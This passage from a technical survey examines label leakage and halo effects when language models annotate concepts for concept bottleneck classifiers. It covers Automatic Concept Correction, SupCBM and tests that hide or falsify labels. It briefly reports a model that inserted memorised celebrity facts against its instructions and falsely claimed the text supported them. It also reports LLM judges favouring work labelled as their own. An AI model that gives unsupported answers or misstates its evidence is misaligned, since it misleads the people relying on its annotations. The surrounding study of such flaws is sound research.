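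There is also evidence that an overall preference need not dominate the separate judgements. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one at a time, and choose an overall winner separately. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute judgements, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two models that were strongly biased by the order of the responses. If preferences dictated attribute judgements, models that chose different winners should have disagreed about most attributes.

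The gap is small, but the calculation includes only judgements that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. This excludes many close calls, where the halo effect should matter most. Agreement between models that picked different winners was also much lower for some attributes that bear directly on quality, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

### From quality ratings to concepts

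These studies concern ratings of quality, such as how well an essay argues or how clear a chatbot's answer is. The concepts in a concept bottleneck model are often narrower and more factual, such as whether a reviewer had to wait for a table. An overall verdict may have less influence on a narrow question that the text clearly answers, and more influence on one that the text barely addresses. We therefore can't infer the size of the halo effect in concept scores from its size in essay scores.

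There is little direct evidence on concept annotation. In *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage* (2026), GPT-4o read 200 reviews of the Pashupatinath temple in Nepal and marked which of nine aspects each review mentioned. Only 54.8% of its marks matched the reference answers. It wrongly marked an aspect as mentioned in about 220 of the 1,291 cases where the aspect was absent. GPT-4o also had to quote a supporting passage for each mark, and all but 14 of its 487 passages appeared in the reviews, so most of the false marks were supported with real text about something else.

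Halo could account for many of these errors, but the temple study did not test whether they followed the reviewers' overall verdicts. If GPT-4o wrongly marked aspects as positive in glowing reviews and negative in hostile ones, that would be a sign of halo. Debole and colleagues measure total leakage in concept scores from foundation models, but not whether a guess at the label caused it. Finding that out requires an experiment that hides or changes the label.

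Some features of a prompt could plausibly make halo worse, though this is untested. If the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", the model can copy the reviewer's verdict, which it can't do for a question about the number of dishes on the menu. Labelled examples could also teach the model that concept answers follow the task label, if they do so in those examples. The worked example in the Text Bottleneck Model, in which a furious review gets "uncertain" for build quality, should teach the opposite.

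Leaving out a "not mentioned" option should also matter, because the model must then choose an answer even when the text gives no evidence for one. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for.

### Predicting the concept or reporting the evidence

If a restaurant review praises the food but never mentions the service, a good forecaster would say the service was probably fine. Restaurants with good kitchens often have good staff, and a diner who had received poor service would probably have mentioned it.

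Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the diners whose reviews don't mention the service had good service. Of those, 60% were delighted overall, compared with 20% of the diners who had poor service. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a delighted diner had good service is:

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.875

For a diner who was not delighted, the probability that the service was good is 0.54. An annotator asked for this probability should give 0.54 for those diners and the corresponding figure for delighted ones. Answering 0.7 every time would ignore whether the diner was delighted and make the forecasts worse.

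Some applications need to infer missing ratings from the ratings available. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) deals with websites that require an overall rating but let reviewers skip the ratings for separate aspects. Its data included 199,810 reviews with an overall rating and at least one missing aspect rating. The researchers built a system to fill the gaps, partly by using how ratings of different aspects correlate. They point out that a product that smells "skunky" is unlikely to get a good rating for taste.

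Such forecasts cause trouble when a label predictor uses them to explain the overall rating. In the restaurant example, the forecast is 0.875 for every delighted reviewer and 0.54 for everyone else. The service score therefore identifies the delighted reviewers perfectly, although none of them mentioned the service. It leaks 0.90 bits about the label under the conditional measure, which counts the information a score adds once the true concept is known. Yet every forecast is as good as the available information allows. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove the leak here, since both are above one half and would become yes, but it would also remove everything the forecaster had learned.

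Explaining the rating by the service is circular here. The review contains no evidence about the service, so the annotator infers good service from the reviewer's delight, and the classifier then uses good service to predict that delight. The praise for the food counts twice, once under food quality and once under service. An owner who averaged the service scores to learn what customers think of the staff would largely be measuring what they think of the cooking.

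The forecaster and the critic of the forecast define the concept differently. The forecaster means the service the diner received, which the review may leave out, while the critic wants to know what in the review supports the predicted rating and so means the review's account of the service, for which "not mentioned" is a possible value. That value can still help predict the rating. If unhappy diners mention the service more often, not mentioning it is a mildly good sign, and a classifier that uses it is relying on a real property of the text.

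The instruction therefore has to make clear whether the annotator should estimate the concept from every cue or report only what the text says about it. "How likely is it that this diner had good service?" calls for an estimate, while "What does the review say about the service, if anything?" calls only for evidence. "Was the service good?" could mean either, and a score built from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone can't distinguish mixed evidence from a lack of evidence.

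*Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) includes a more explicit prompt, which reserves "unknown" for an aspect the text gives no information about and "neutral" for indifference. The prompt also includes a warning that a text can address a broad aspect such as service without naming it. Under that rule, a remark that the plates arrived within minutes would count as evidence about the service, but praise for the soup would not.

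### What models do when the text is silent

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether models keep to the evidence when clearly instructed to. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person either the name of one of 995 public figures or a control name, such as an invented one. In one text, the only details are that the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening. Three commercial models had to report the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. They could answer "cannot determine".

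One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the public figure's real occupation in 17.0% of these texts, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did so for the invented names. Given a text about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, it labeled her occupation as entertainment, and its reasoning included the claim that the text identified her as an entertainer. On these three questions, 98.6% of Luna's unsupported answers were true of the celebrity. Wang and Song call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid". Checking Luna's unsupported answers against outside facts would expose almost none of them.

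Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time on occupation, age and country. But all three models often inferred gender from the name despite the instruction. A first name is a good predictor of gender, so the models were again giving the answer they predicted was likely.

In other texts, Wang and Song stated details that contradicted the celebrity's real ones, such as making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. None of the three models then answered with the memorized details. The contrast supports one part of the halo mechanism, that outside clues affect answers where the text gives no information but not where it is clear. But the clue in this experiment was a famous name rather than a guess at a task label, so the 17% is not an estimate of label leakage.

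The wording of the instructions strongly affected Luna's answers. When an added sentence promised a bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine", the gap in occupation answers between celebrities and invented names grew from 17.0 to 29.3 percentage points. When the sentence instead warned that annotators with low accuracy against expert labels would be removed, the gap grew to 25.7 points. The warning rewards being right about the person, so it pushes the model towards predicting the facts instead of reporting what the text says, even though it sounds like a demand for care.

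The bonus comes closest here to testing the effect of leaving out the "not mentioned" option, since it discourages that answer without removing it. In another experiment by Wang and Song, models had to rate every job applicant's leadership from 1 to 10, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini, which had never supplied a missing occupation, age or country, gave applicants with an unknown name an average of 1.08 and those with a celebrity's name 0.28 points more. Requiring a rating may have allowed Gemini's impression of the celebrity to affect its answer, but the difference may also have arisen because leadership is vaguer than occupation. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

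## Pipelines that put the label into the concepts or the scores

A concept score can encode the label even if the annotator never tries to guess the label. The people who build a concept bottleneck have the true labels of their training texts, and they can use those labels to choose the concepts or edit the scores. Choosing concepts this way can produce a concept that restates the label, and editing the scores can write the label into them directly.

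### Searching for concepts that reduce errors

The Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and makes 30 attempts to add one. In each attempt, it looks for training texts that have similar concept scores but that it predicts badly. In an example from Ludan and colleagues, a 3-star restaurant review praises the food and atmosphere but complains about the limited menu, while a 5-star review praises everything, including the choice of dishes. Both reviews score +1 for food quality and +1 for atmosphere, so a classifier that uses only those two scores has to predict the same rating for both, but a score for menu variety would separate them.

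GPT-4 then receives a description of the dataset, up to 20 of the badly predicted texts with their true labels, and lists of the concepts the system has already accepted or rejected. It proposes a new concept, and a second prompt cleans up the wording. The system scores the training texts on the new concept and refits the label predictor. It keeps the concept if predictions on a random subset of 100 training texts improve by more than a set threshold.

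Using labels to select features is standard practice, and it does no harm if it leads to a question about the menu. But the system keeps whatever improves prediction, and nothing improves prediction more than a concept whose value is the label itself. A new score can remove at most the uncertainty about the label that the existing scores leave:

I(Ĉ_new;Y|Ĉ_old) ≤ H(Y|Ĉ_old)

A concept that restates the label reaches this limit at every step if it is answered correctly. Suppose food quality and atmosphere leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about whether a review is positive. Menu variety might remove 0.1 bits, while "overall restaurant quality" could remove all 0.6. Including that concept would also leave so little error that later, more specific concepts might not pass the threshold.

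The prompts do little to prevent this. The generation prompt includes the sentence "Good concepts are those that separate texts with one label from another". It has an instruction not to repeat earlier concepts, but none against repeating the task. The clean-up prompt covers faults such as overlapping answers and leading questions. One of its worked examples is "review sentiment", which asks for the overall feeling towards a product. The sample solution fixes the overlapping answers but keeps the concept, even though it is the same as the classification task for the paper's Amazon product reviews, which are labelled only positive or negative.

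### How many concepts restate the task

Three members of the research team reviewed the concepts the system had generated for six datasets and settled disagreements by majority vote. On average, they judged that 15% of the concepts leaked the label, meaning that the concept directly performs the task. They also judged 25% redundant, 9% too difficult, 6% too subjective and 1% irrelevant. The concepts for the sentiment of lines of poetry had high rates of almost every fault, while those for hate speech were mostly just redundant.

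The 15% is a share of concepts and a poor measure of their influence, since one heavily weighted concept can determine most predictions while twenty others adjust them slightly. Five repeated runs on one set of restaurant reviews give a better idea of what such concepts contribute. The mean squared errors of the five classifiers were 0.29, 0.36, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.48, and Ludan and colleagues note that the best two both contained label-restating concepts, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". GPT-4's error when it predicted the stars directly was 0.27, only slightly lower than the best classifier's. Five runs are too few to show that the restating concepts caused the lower error, but anyone choosing a classifier by error alone would have chosen one that contained them.

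Ludan and colleagues use "leak" differently from the information-theoretic definitions, which don't count a correct score as leakage when the concept restates the label. Checking GPT-4's answers against human answers won't reveal these concepts either, because people would answer the same way, so someone has to read the questions to find them. Even when the scores are correct, such concepts make the explanation less informative. A user who learns that a review got 5 stars because the overall quality was high still doesn't know what GPT-4 based that judgement on.

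A concept that restates the label also helps only as much as the annotator can do the task. In the sample prompt for detecting fake news, one accepted concept is "misleading information", defined as false or misleading statements, which is close to the label. But GPT-4 could not look anything up, and the fake news classifier was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% when GPT-4 classified the articles directly.

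### Is "customer recommendation" the star rating in other words?

Some concepts are hard to separate from the label. In the restaurant example that Ludan and colleagues use throughout, "customer recommendation" is one of the two most important concepts, and adding it to the classifier for Yelp reviews reduced the error significantly. But a star rating largely expresses whether the reviewer thinks others should go. If the review doesn't mention a recommendation, GPT-4 can only infer one from the general tone, which makes the concept score effectively a rating.

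A reviewer may or may not write down a recommendation, and it can differ from the rating. A diner might give a restaurant 4 stars and still advise parents of small children to stay away. So the wording of the question matters a lot. The answer to "Would this customer recommend the restaurant?" is an overall verdict, while the answer to "Does the reviewer explicitly advise others to go or to stay away?", with "neither" as an option, depends on a particular statement in the text.

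A strong correlation with the rating doesn't show whether a concept leaks the label, because food quality may correlate just as strongly. It is more useful to ask whether the concept's score could change while the rating stayed the same, and what the explanation is for. Explicit recommendations could help a website find ratings that contradict their own reviews, but a restaurant owner would learn almost nothing from them about why customers give 2 stars. It would help to report the classifier's accuracy with and without such concepts.

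Label names can also enter through the possible answers. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a language model classifies texts and then annotates them with concepts. The value of each concept is the set of classes it supports. In the paper's toy example, a mushy papaya gets the value "not tasty" for softness, which records the verdict that the softness favours but not how soft the papaya is. This suits the method's purpose of explaining how the language model reaches its own verdicts. In a concept bottleneck meant to predict the true label, such answers would let the annotator record its verdict under every concept. The answers don't necessarily reveal the verdict completely. For film reviews, a logistic regression on selected concepts recovered the models' verdicts 80% to 84% of the time.

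### Editing the scores with the true label

Sun and colleagues use the labels after scoring. Their scores come from a sentence-embedding model, not from a language model's answers. ChatGPT supplies the concepts one class at a time, so every concept belongs to a class. For Yelp reviews, for example, it lists features that are common in negative reviews and then features that are common in positive ones.

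A step called Automatic Concept Correction then changes the scores of the training texts:

- If the score is positive and the concept belongs to the text's true class, the score stays as it is.
- Otherwise, the score becomes 0.

Take a reviewer who loved the food but found the prices outrageous, and whose review has the label "negative". The concepts in this table come from the prompts for Yelp reviews, and the scores are invented:

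| Concept | Class of the concept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | Positive | 0.45 | 0 |
| Great value for the price | Positive | 0.20 | 0 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unprofessional service | Negative | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Broken products | Negative | −0.05 | 0 |

The correction rightly removes the score for great value. But it also removes the accurate score for delicious food, and it keeps the score for unprofessional service even though there is nothing about service in the review.

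Every score that is still nonzero after the edit belongs to the true class, so the pattern of nonzero scores identifies the label. As long as each text has at least one positive score in its own class, the remaining uncertainty H(Y|Ĉ) is zero. The edited scores then contain all the information in the label, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes, 2 bits for the four topics of the AG News dataset and 3.8 bits for the fourteen categories of DBpedia. Rounding the scores to yes or no would not remove this information, because the pattern of zeros would remain.

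### What the network learns from the edited scores

The correction needs the true label, so it can't be applied to new texts. Sun and colleagues therefore train a network, such as RoBERTa, to reproduce the edited scores from the text alone, and use it to score new texts. The network has to infer a text's class to reproduce the zeros.

A simplified case shows how the class gets into each score. If a network minimises the squared difference from the edited scores, its best output for concept i is:

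P(the text belongs to the class of concept i) × max(0, original score for concept i)

Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to the review in the table being negative. It should then give delicious food a score of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 and unprofessional service a score of 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Unprofessional service scores three times as high, even though the reviewer loved the food and never mentioned the service. Sun and colleagues train their network with a different similarity measure, so the formula only approximates their system, but their network also has to estimate the class to match its targets.

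The correction raised accuracy on all four of their datasets. The black-box model in the last column is the same RoBERTa network, trained to predict the label directly:

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews (2 classes) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (4 classes) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
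| DBpedia (14 classes) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, the gains were somewhat smaller, ranging from 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The corrected classifiers perform about as well as the black box, as we'd expect if the concept layer had learned to classify the texts. But better concept scores could also raise accuracy, so these results alone can't show how much of the gain came from leakage. One could test this by assigning the concepts to classes at random and applying the same correction. The edited scores would be mostly meaningless as measures of the concepts, but they would still identify the class. If accuracy still rose, the label would be the likely reason.

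### The case for the correction

Embedding similarity measures concepts crudely, and Sun and colleagues point out that it can disagree with human reasoning. Knowing the class helps to rule out some of these mistakes. For example, a DBpedia article about a plant should not score on "the artist's born date", and setting that score to zero is almost certainly right. An earlier version of the work, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), adds that the correction happens before training and uses no information about the test texts. The accuracies in the table are therefore genuine, and the correction isn't cheating in the usual sense.

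The argument is weaker for reviews, which often contain both praise and complaints. Sun and colleagues describe the correction on their project page as ensuring "concept-class alignment", but a user who reads the scores as an explanation needs them to align with the text.

Sun and colleagues also cite ratings by paid online workers as evidence that the explanations are faithful. In one test, workers saw a concept with the five texts that scored highest on it and rated the match from 1 to 5. The corrected classifiers averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for classifiers trained on concept labels from Llama 3 8B. In the larger of two such studies in the paper's earlier version, the corrected classifiers scored 3.92 and randomly chosen texts scored 3.08, so a score near 3 is very weak evidence of a match. In another test, workers compared two classifiers' explanations for the same text. They preferred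 the corrected classifier's explanation to the Llama-based classifier's about half the time, and the other answers were ties or favored the Llama-based classifier. The most relevant comparison is in the earlier version, where workers preferred explanations from classifiers with the correction to explanations from classifiers without it.

These ratings are weak evidence against leakage, and the preference for corrected explanations may even result from leakage. The workers saw the predicted class next to each explanation. A sample question shows two "negative" predictions, one explained by poor customer service, rude staff and three other faults, and the other by a mixture that includes "excellent odor removal" and "overpriced". The first list looks more sensible with a negative prediction, regardless of the review's content. The correction pushes the network towards lists in which every concept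 fits the class. The test with the five highest-scoring texts also leaves out texts that have the right class but don't mention the concept, where leakage should be easiest to see.

The explanations that Sun and colleagues print for randomly selected texts include several such cases. One reviewer complains that a $25 haircut now costs $32. The five main reasons for the negative prediction include excessive fees, which fits, but also excessive ads, low-quality materials and the lack of a valet service. Another reviewer likes a restaurant's food, helpful staff and reasonably priced sushi. The reasons for that positive prediction include engaging podcasts, quick and easy setup and clear signage. In the earlier version, Sun and colleagues explain the prediction for the same restaurant review with friendly staff, a clean ambiance, amazing flavors, a great warranty and delicious food. The two lists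 have nothing in common except that all ten concepts are typical of positive reviews. Inaccurate embeddings could be partly responsible, but scores driven by the class would also produce explanations like these.

There is also evidence that the scores reflect the text of a review and not only its class. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from their Yelp classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews strongly implied that something was overpriced. In one of them, the diner loved the lobster tails, and after the removal the classifier relied on "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes". The network had therefore kept some positive scores for a review that it had classified as negative. Its scores combine information about the class and the text, but neither the accuracies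 nor the ratings show in what proportion.

### The claim that using the label reduces leakage

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), a different research group, use the label in much the same way and argue that this reduces leakage. For their image classifier, SupCBM, GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class, such as a bird's beak, and six descriptions of each part. The system annotates each training image only with concepts from the list for its true class. For each part, it marks the two descriptions that best match the image as present, so each image gets ten concepts. All other concepts count as absent.

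SupCBM has no trained label predictor. A fixed table records which concepts belong to which class, and the score for a class is the sum of its concepts' probabilities:

score for class j = Σᵢ Ĉᵢ × Tᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is 1 if concept i is on the list for class j, and 0 otherwise. Sun, Yuan and colleagues argue that this prevents leakage in two ways. First, the annotation leaves out irrelevant concepts, which a label predictor could otherwise exploit. Second, a concept shared by two classes adds the same amount to both sums, so only concepts unique to one of them can distinguish the classes.

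The second point limits what the classifier can do with the scores, since it can't learn an elaborate code from small differences in shared concepts. But it doesn't show that the scores of the unique concepts are accurate, and the way the images are annotated is a reason to doubt that they are. If a bird's beak is hidden behind a branch, the system still marks two descriptions of a beak as present, because the species has a beak on its list. If a bird has a pointed beak but GPT-4 didn't list one for its species, the system marks the pointed beak as absent. Two images showing the same beak can therefore get different annotations because their labels differ. The training also directly rewards the concept layer for predicting the right class, with 30% of the weight.

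SupCBM was about as accurate as a classifier that uses the image features without any concepts. It scored 85.98% against 86.41% on bird species, and 70.11% against 70.10% on a set of 100 kinds of object. To measure leakage, the researchers removed the most important concepts step by step, reasoning that a classifier with little leakage should lose accuracy quickly because it has little hidden information to use instead. SupCBM lost accuracy faster than the classifiers they compared it with. A classifier with random, meaningless concepts was still right about 90% of the time on pictures of flowers after the top 10% of its concepts were removed.

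This test can detect leakage that is spread over many scores, as in the example with eleven concepts unrelated to the label, but it misses leakage concentrated in a few. For example, a classifier might have one concept score per class, each a copy of the network's prediction for that class. These scores consist entirely of leakage, but removing one makes its class impossible to recognise, so accuracy falls at once and the test finds almost no leakage.

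### Both claims against the definition

Automatic Concept Correction can remove wrong scores, which is the argument for using it, and still cause leakage. In a constructed example, half of the reviews are positive. Ten concepts from the positive class, such as good parking, are true of none of the reviews, but the embedding model wrongly gives each concept a positive score in a random 20% of them, regardless of label. The correction removes all of these errors from the negative reviews and none from the positive ones, so a positive score on any of the ten concepts now identifies a review as positive.

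| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Information about the label per score | 0 bits | 0.108 bits |
| Accuracy of calling a review positive if any score is above zero | 50% | 95% |

In the first row, a score is right if it is zero, since none of the concepts is present. The last row is based on the assumption that errors for different concepts are independent.

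After the correction, 89% of positive reviews and no negative reviews have at least one score above zero, which gives the 95%. The correction makes the scores more accurate but also more misleading. It is harmless only if the scores it leaves unchanged are also right, or if their errors are unrelated to the label.

SupCBM's annotations fail the same test, since images with the same true concepts get different annotations if their class labels differ. Whether a leakage measure detects this depends on which concept labels it uses as the reference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(Ĉ;Y|C), where C is the hard concept labels. If those labels were made using the class label and already identify it, H(Y|C) is zero, so the measured leakage is zero too. Debole and colleagues' proposed measure has the same weakness, because it counts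 leakage only where predicted concepts reveal more about the class label than the reference concepts do. Measuring leakage in either system therefore requires concept labels from someone who annotated the text or image without using its class label.

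## Testing the annotator with the label hidden or changed

Reviewers of clinical prediction models check whether the people who assessed the predictors already knew the patients' outcomes, because that knowledge could influence borderline assessments. According to *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, the assessors were not blind to the outcome for 30 of 39 models.

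A label-ablated prompt leaves out the task, the label names and other hints of the label. If researchers score the same texts with both the original prompt and the ablated one, any change in the concept scores comes from the change in the prompt. The ablated prompt only partly blinds the language model, because the model can still infer the label from the text.

### Five versions of one prompt

A fuller test changes the prompt in steps while keeping the reviews, the model and its settings the same. Each call covers one concept, so that answers about other concepts can't affect its score.

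| Version | What the annotator receives for the concept "service" |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | An explanation that a classifier will use the scores to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable; a question with the answers "favourable", "unfavourable" and "not mentioned"; the review |
| Task removed | The same question and review, without the explanation |
| Label-ablated | A question about how the staff treated the diner, with the answers "attentive", "inattentive", "mixed" and "not mentioned"; the review |
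| Verdict masked | The label-ablated question; the review with sentences such as "Five stars from us" blanked out |
| False label | The label-ablated question; the whole review; a statement that gives the opposite of the reviewer's real verdict |

If removing the explanation changes the scores, the annotator was using information about the task. Any further change under the label-ablated prompt comes from the wording of the question and answers. Masking the verdict shows how much the annotator relied on the reviewer's summary of the visit. Using a false label shows whether the annotator follows a verdict that the rest of the review contradicts.

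Removing only the task from the annotation prompt can leave label names in the concept definitions. In the system of Butler and colleagues, the prompt contains only the definitions and the text. But for the task of sorting news articles into four topics, including sports, the definition with the largest weight is whether the article contains "sports-specific terminology". An ablated version could mention names of athletes, team abbreviations and game scores without using the word "sports". Even then, a list of ten definitions might reveal the task, which is another reason to ask the annotator about one at a time.

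### The gap at a fixed concept value

As with the essay scores, a raw correlation between the concept scores and the label would mix halo with real links, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a paper on language learners' writing, one rater's overall marks correlated more strongly with the reference scores for complexity (0.763) than the same rater's complexity marks did (0.737).

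To set the real links aside, the test compares texts that have the same trusted concept value but different labels:

gap(c) = P(Ĉ = positive | C = c, Y = favourable) − P(Ĉ = positive | C = c, Y = unfavourable)

Here "positive" also covers "attentive" and the equivalent answers in the other prompts. If the gap is zero for every possible answer and every value of c, the score contains no information about the label beyond what the concept provides, so the conditional mutual information I(Ĉ;Y|C) is zero. For soft scores, one can compare the two groups' average scores, although this misses differences in spread.

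The trusted values have to come from another source, and *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides them for restaurant reviews. It contains 15,089 short texts based on 2,299 real reviews. Five crowdworkers labelled each text for food, service, ambiance and noise, choosing "unknown" if the text expressed no opinion on that aspect. They also gave each text an overall rating from 1 to 5 stars. The texts labelled "unknown" for service are the best place to look for leakage, because they give the annotator no direct evidence about service.

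The following constructed example uses only reviews that never mention service:

| | Full prompt | Label-ablated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews with a positive service score | 60% | 35% |
| Unfavourable reviews with a positive service score | 10% | 12% |
| Gap | 50 points | 23 points |
| Information about the label per score | 0.214 bits | 0.055 bits |

The last row assumes equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, and treats the score as either positive or not.

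The gap falls by 27 points. If the two prompts explain the concept equally well, the hints in the full prompt caused those 27 points. Nearly all of them come from favourable reviews, where the annotator had been giving credit for service that the reviewer had not described. A developer can remove this part of the gap by rewriting the prompt.

The remaining 23 points don't depend on those hints. A halo effect from the rest of the review is the most likely source, but the reference labels could also be wrong. The crowdworkers may have chosen "unknown" where the annotator reasonably counted an indirect remark, such as one about how fast the plates arrived, as evidence of good service. If favourable reviews contain more such remarks, some of the 23 points reflect evidence that the crowdworkers missed. Someone can check this by looking for a passage that justifies the score in each favourable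 review that still received a positive one.

The relevant gap depends on which prompt the classifier uses. On these reviews, the gap is 50 points with the full prompt and 23 with the ablated prompt. The 27-point difference measures only how much changing the prompt reduced the gap.

Small samples are too imprecise for this test. With 50 reviews in each group, the fall of 27 points would have a margin of error of about 23 points if the two prompts were tested on separate reviews. With 200 in each group, the margin would be about 11. Using the same reviews for both prompts usually narrows the margin further, because an unusual review then affects the gap under both prompts. Running each prompt twice also shows how often answers vary under the same prompt.

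### When the shorter prompt is also less clear

An ablated prompt usually contains less information than the original, so the annotator may misinterpret the concept. The resulting errors can shrink the gap even if the annotator relies on the label as much as before.

The numbers in the example could arise in this way. Suppose that, with the shorter prompt, the annotator answers as before for 46% of reviews. For the other 54%, it misunderstands the question and gives a positive score 14% of the time, regardless of the review. Favourable reviews would then get a positive score 35% of the time and unfavourable ones 12%, as in the table. The label would still influence the annotator as strongly as before whenever it understood the question.

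Reviews that clearly praise the service can expose this problem. The confused annotator would give a positive score to only about 54% of them, even if it had scored all of them correctly with the full prompt. If the annotator stays accurate on clear reviews with the label-ablated prompt, while the gap shrinks on reviews that don't mention the service, that is much better evidence that the hints mattered.

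A second check uses a control prompt that keeps the full explanation of the concept but replaces the description of the real task with one of similar length and detail about something unrelated, such as whether the reviewer visited on a weekday. If the gap stays near 23 points, the loss of detail did not cause the fall. If it returns to 50, the shorter prompt was probably just harder to follow. The label-ablated answers also need careful interpretation, because "attentive" is narrower than "favourable" and may change what the annotator counts as good service.

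Camuffo and colleagues used a control of this kind in a study of business models. They added a sentence to an annotation prompt naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer of the business model, and in a third version they named an unknown person instead. The annotations shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points. Because the third version also included a sentence about a backer, the researchers could attribute the shift to the names' fame rather than the extra text.

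### Masking the verdict in the text

Hiding the task achieves little if the text contains the label. McInerney and colleagues noticed this in chest x-ray reports, where radiologists often state the diagnosis that the classifier has to predict. Reading "pneumonia" near the end of a report could affect an annotator's answer about any earlier finding.

Masking is easy when the verdict stands alone, as in "Five stars from us", but evidence and verdict often share a sentence. If a radiologist writes that a patient has "consolidation consistent with pneumonia", deleting the sentence also removes the evidence for consolidation, one of the concepts being scored. It is safer to mask only the words that name the diagnosis and have a person confirm that the evidence for each concept remains. Masking a similar number of neutral words in a second copy would show how much the damage to the text alone affects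 the scores.

A fact-checking experiment in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) shows the effect of such damage. It tested whether a model judges claims by their content or by memorized outcomes. Qwen3-14B, an open model, classified 2,554 claims as true or false without evidence, first with the claims in full and then with names replaced by placeholders.

| | Original claims | Names masked |
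|---|---|---|
| True claims recognised | 42% | 13% |
| False claims recognised | 85% | 94% |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 68% |

Lu and Setiawan interpret the drop for true claims as a sign that the model remembered outcomes, and report that the results moved the opposite way for a control model trained before those outcomes were known. But masking also removed meaning. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so a claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against it became a claim that some country had developed a vaccine to fight some person. The model went from accepting the claim with certainty to rejecting it with certainty, which would be reasonable even for a model with no memory of the event.

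Overall accuracy in the experiment fell by only three points because the changes for true and false claims largely cancelled out, so a test of an annotator should report results for each label separately. An annotator may also have learned the label in training. If it scores the acting in a review of a famous film, for example, it may already have learned that critics hated the film. Neither an ablated prompt nor a masked verdict would hide that, but masking the title and the actors' names might.

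A different approach is to change the verdict by editing the text. The writers who produced the *CEBaB* texts altered one aspect of a review and kept the rest the same. In an example that Abraham and colleagues use to illustrate the data, a diner praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the overall rating is 4 stars. When the edit makes the lobster terrible, the rating falls to 2, but the waiter is just as rude. An annotator should therefore give both versions the same service score. If its service scores tend to fall across many such pairs, something about the food is influencing them.

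These pairs can test the part of the gap that remains when the label is removed from the prompt, because the annotator has to infer the change in verdict from the text. They don't show whether the annotator inferred bad service from an overall verdict or directly from bad food. The data has been public since 2022, so current models may have seen it in training, and a careful test would include new pairs.

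### Stating a false label

A false label makes it possible to change what the annotator believes without touching the text. Researchers give it each review twice, once with a statement that the reviewer's verdict was favourable and once with a statement that it was unfavourable, and compare:

effect = P(Ĉ = positive | told "favourable") − P(Ĉ = positive | told "unfavourable")

Both halves of this comparison contain the same reviews, so the true concept values are identical and nobody has to label them. A clear effect shows that the annotator uses the label when it has one. It doesn't show how much the annotator's own guess at the label affects scores in normal use, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the stated label shifts positive scores by 40 points, and the annotator's guess shifts them just as much. If the guess is right for 90% of favourable and 90% of unfavourable reviews, the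 resulting gap between the two groups would be 40 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 32 points. This is only a guide, because a stated label may well affect scores more than a guess does, or have no effect when it plainly contradicts the review.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related experiment in which the stated label was the author of the work. Ten language models each chose sets of 20 story elements, such as characters and events, from a common list of 200. The models then judged the sets on four 7-point scales. Since nobody wrote new text, a judge couldn't recognise its own style.

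For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored similarly without knowing the source. Each pair had one of the judge's own sets and one from another model. They showed the judge each set under both labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. With three repetitions, there were 4,800 judgements in total.

| Scale | Increase when the label was "your own" |
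|---|---|
| Originality | 0.53 |
| Dimensionality (how much the elements depend on one another) | 0.57 |
| Coherence | 0.29 |
| Tellability (whether the story is worth telling) | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.43 |

All ten judges gave higher average scores to sets labelled as their own. The true source made no significant difference. Compared with their scores without a label, six judges both raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others. The average shift was about 7% of the scale's range.

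When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, on scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised scores by 0.24 for novelty and 0.21 for excitement but lowered them by 0.12 for feasibility. The judges may associate their own work with bold ideas that are hard to carry out, though the experiment doesn't test this. Researchers who annotate concepts should therefore calculate the label's effect on each concept separately, because an average could hide shifts in opposite directions.

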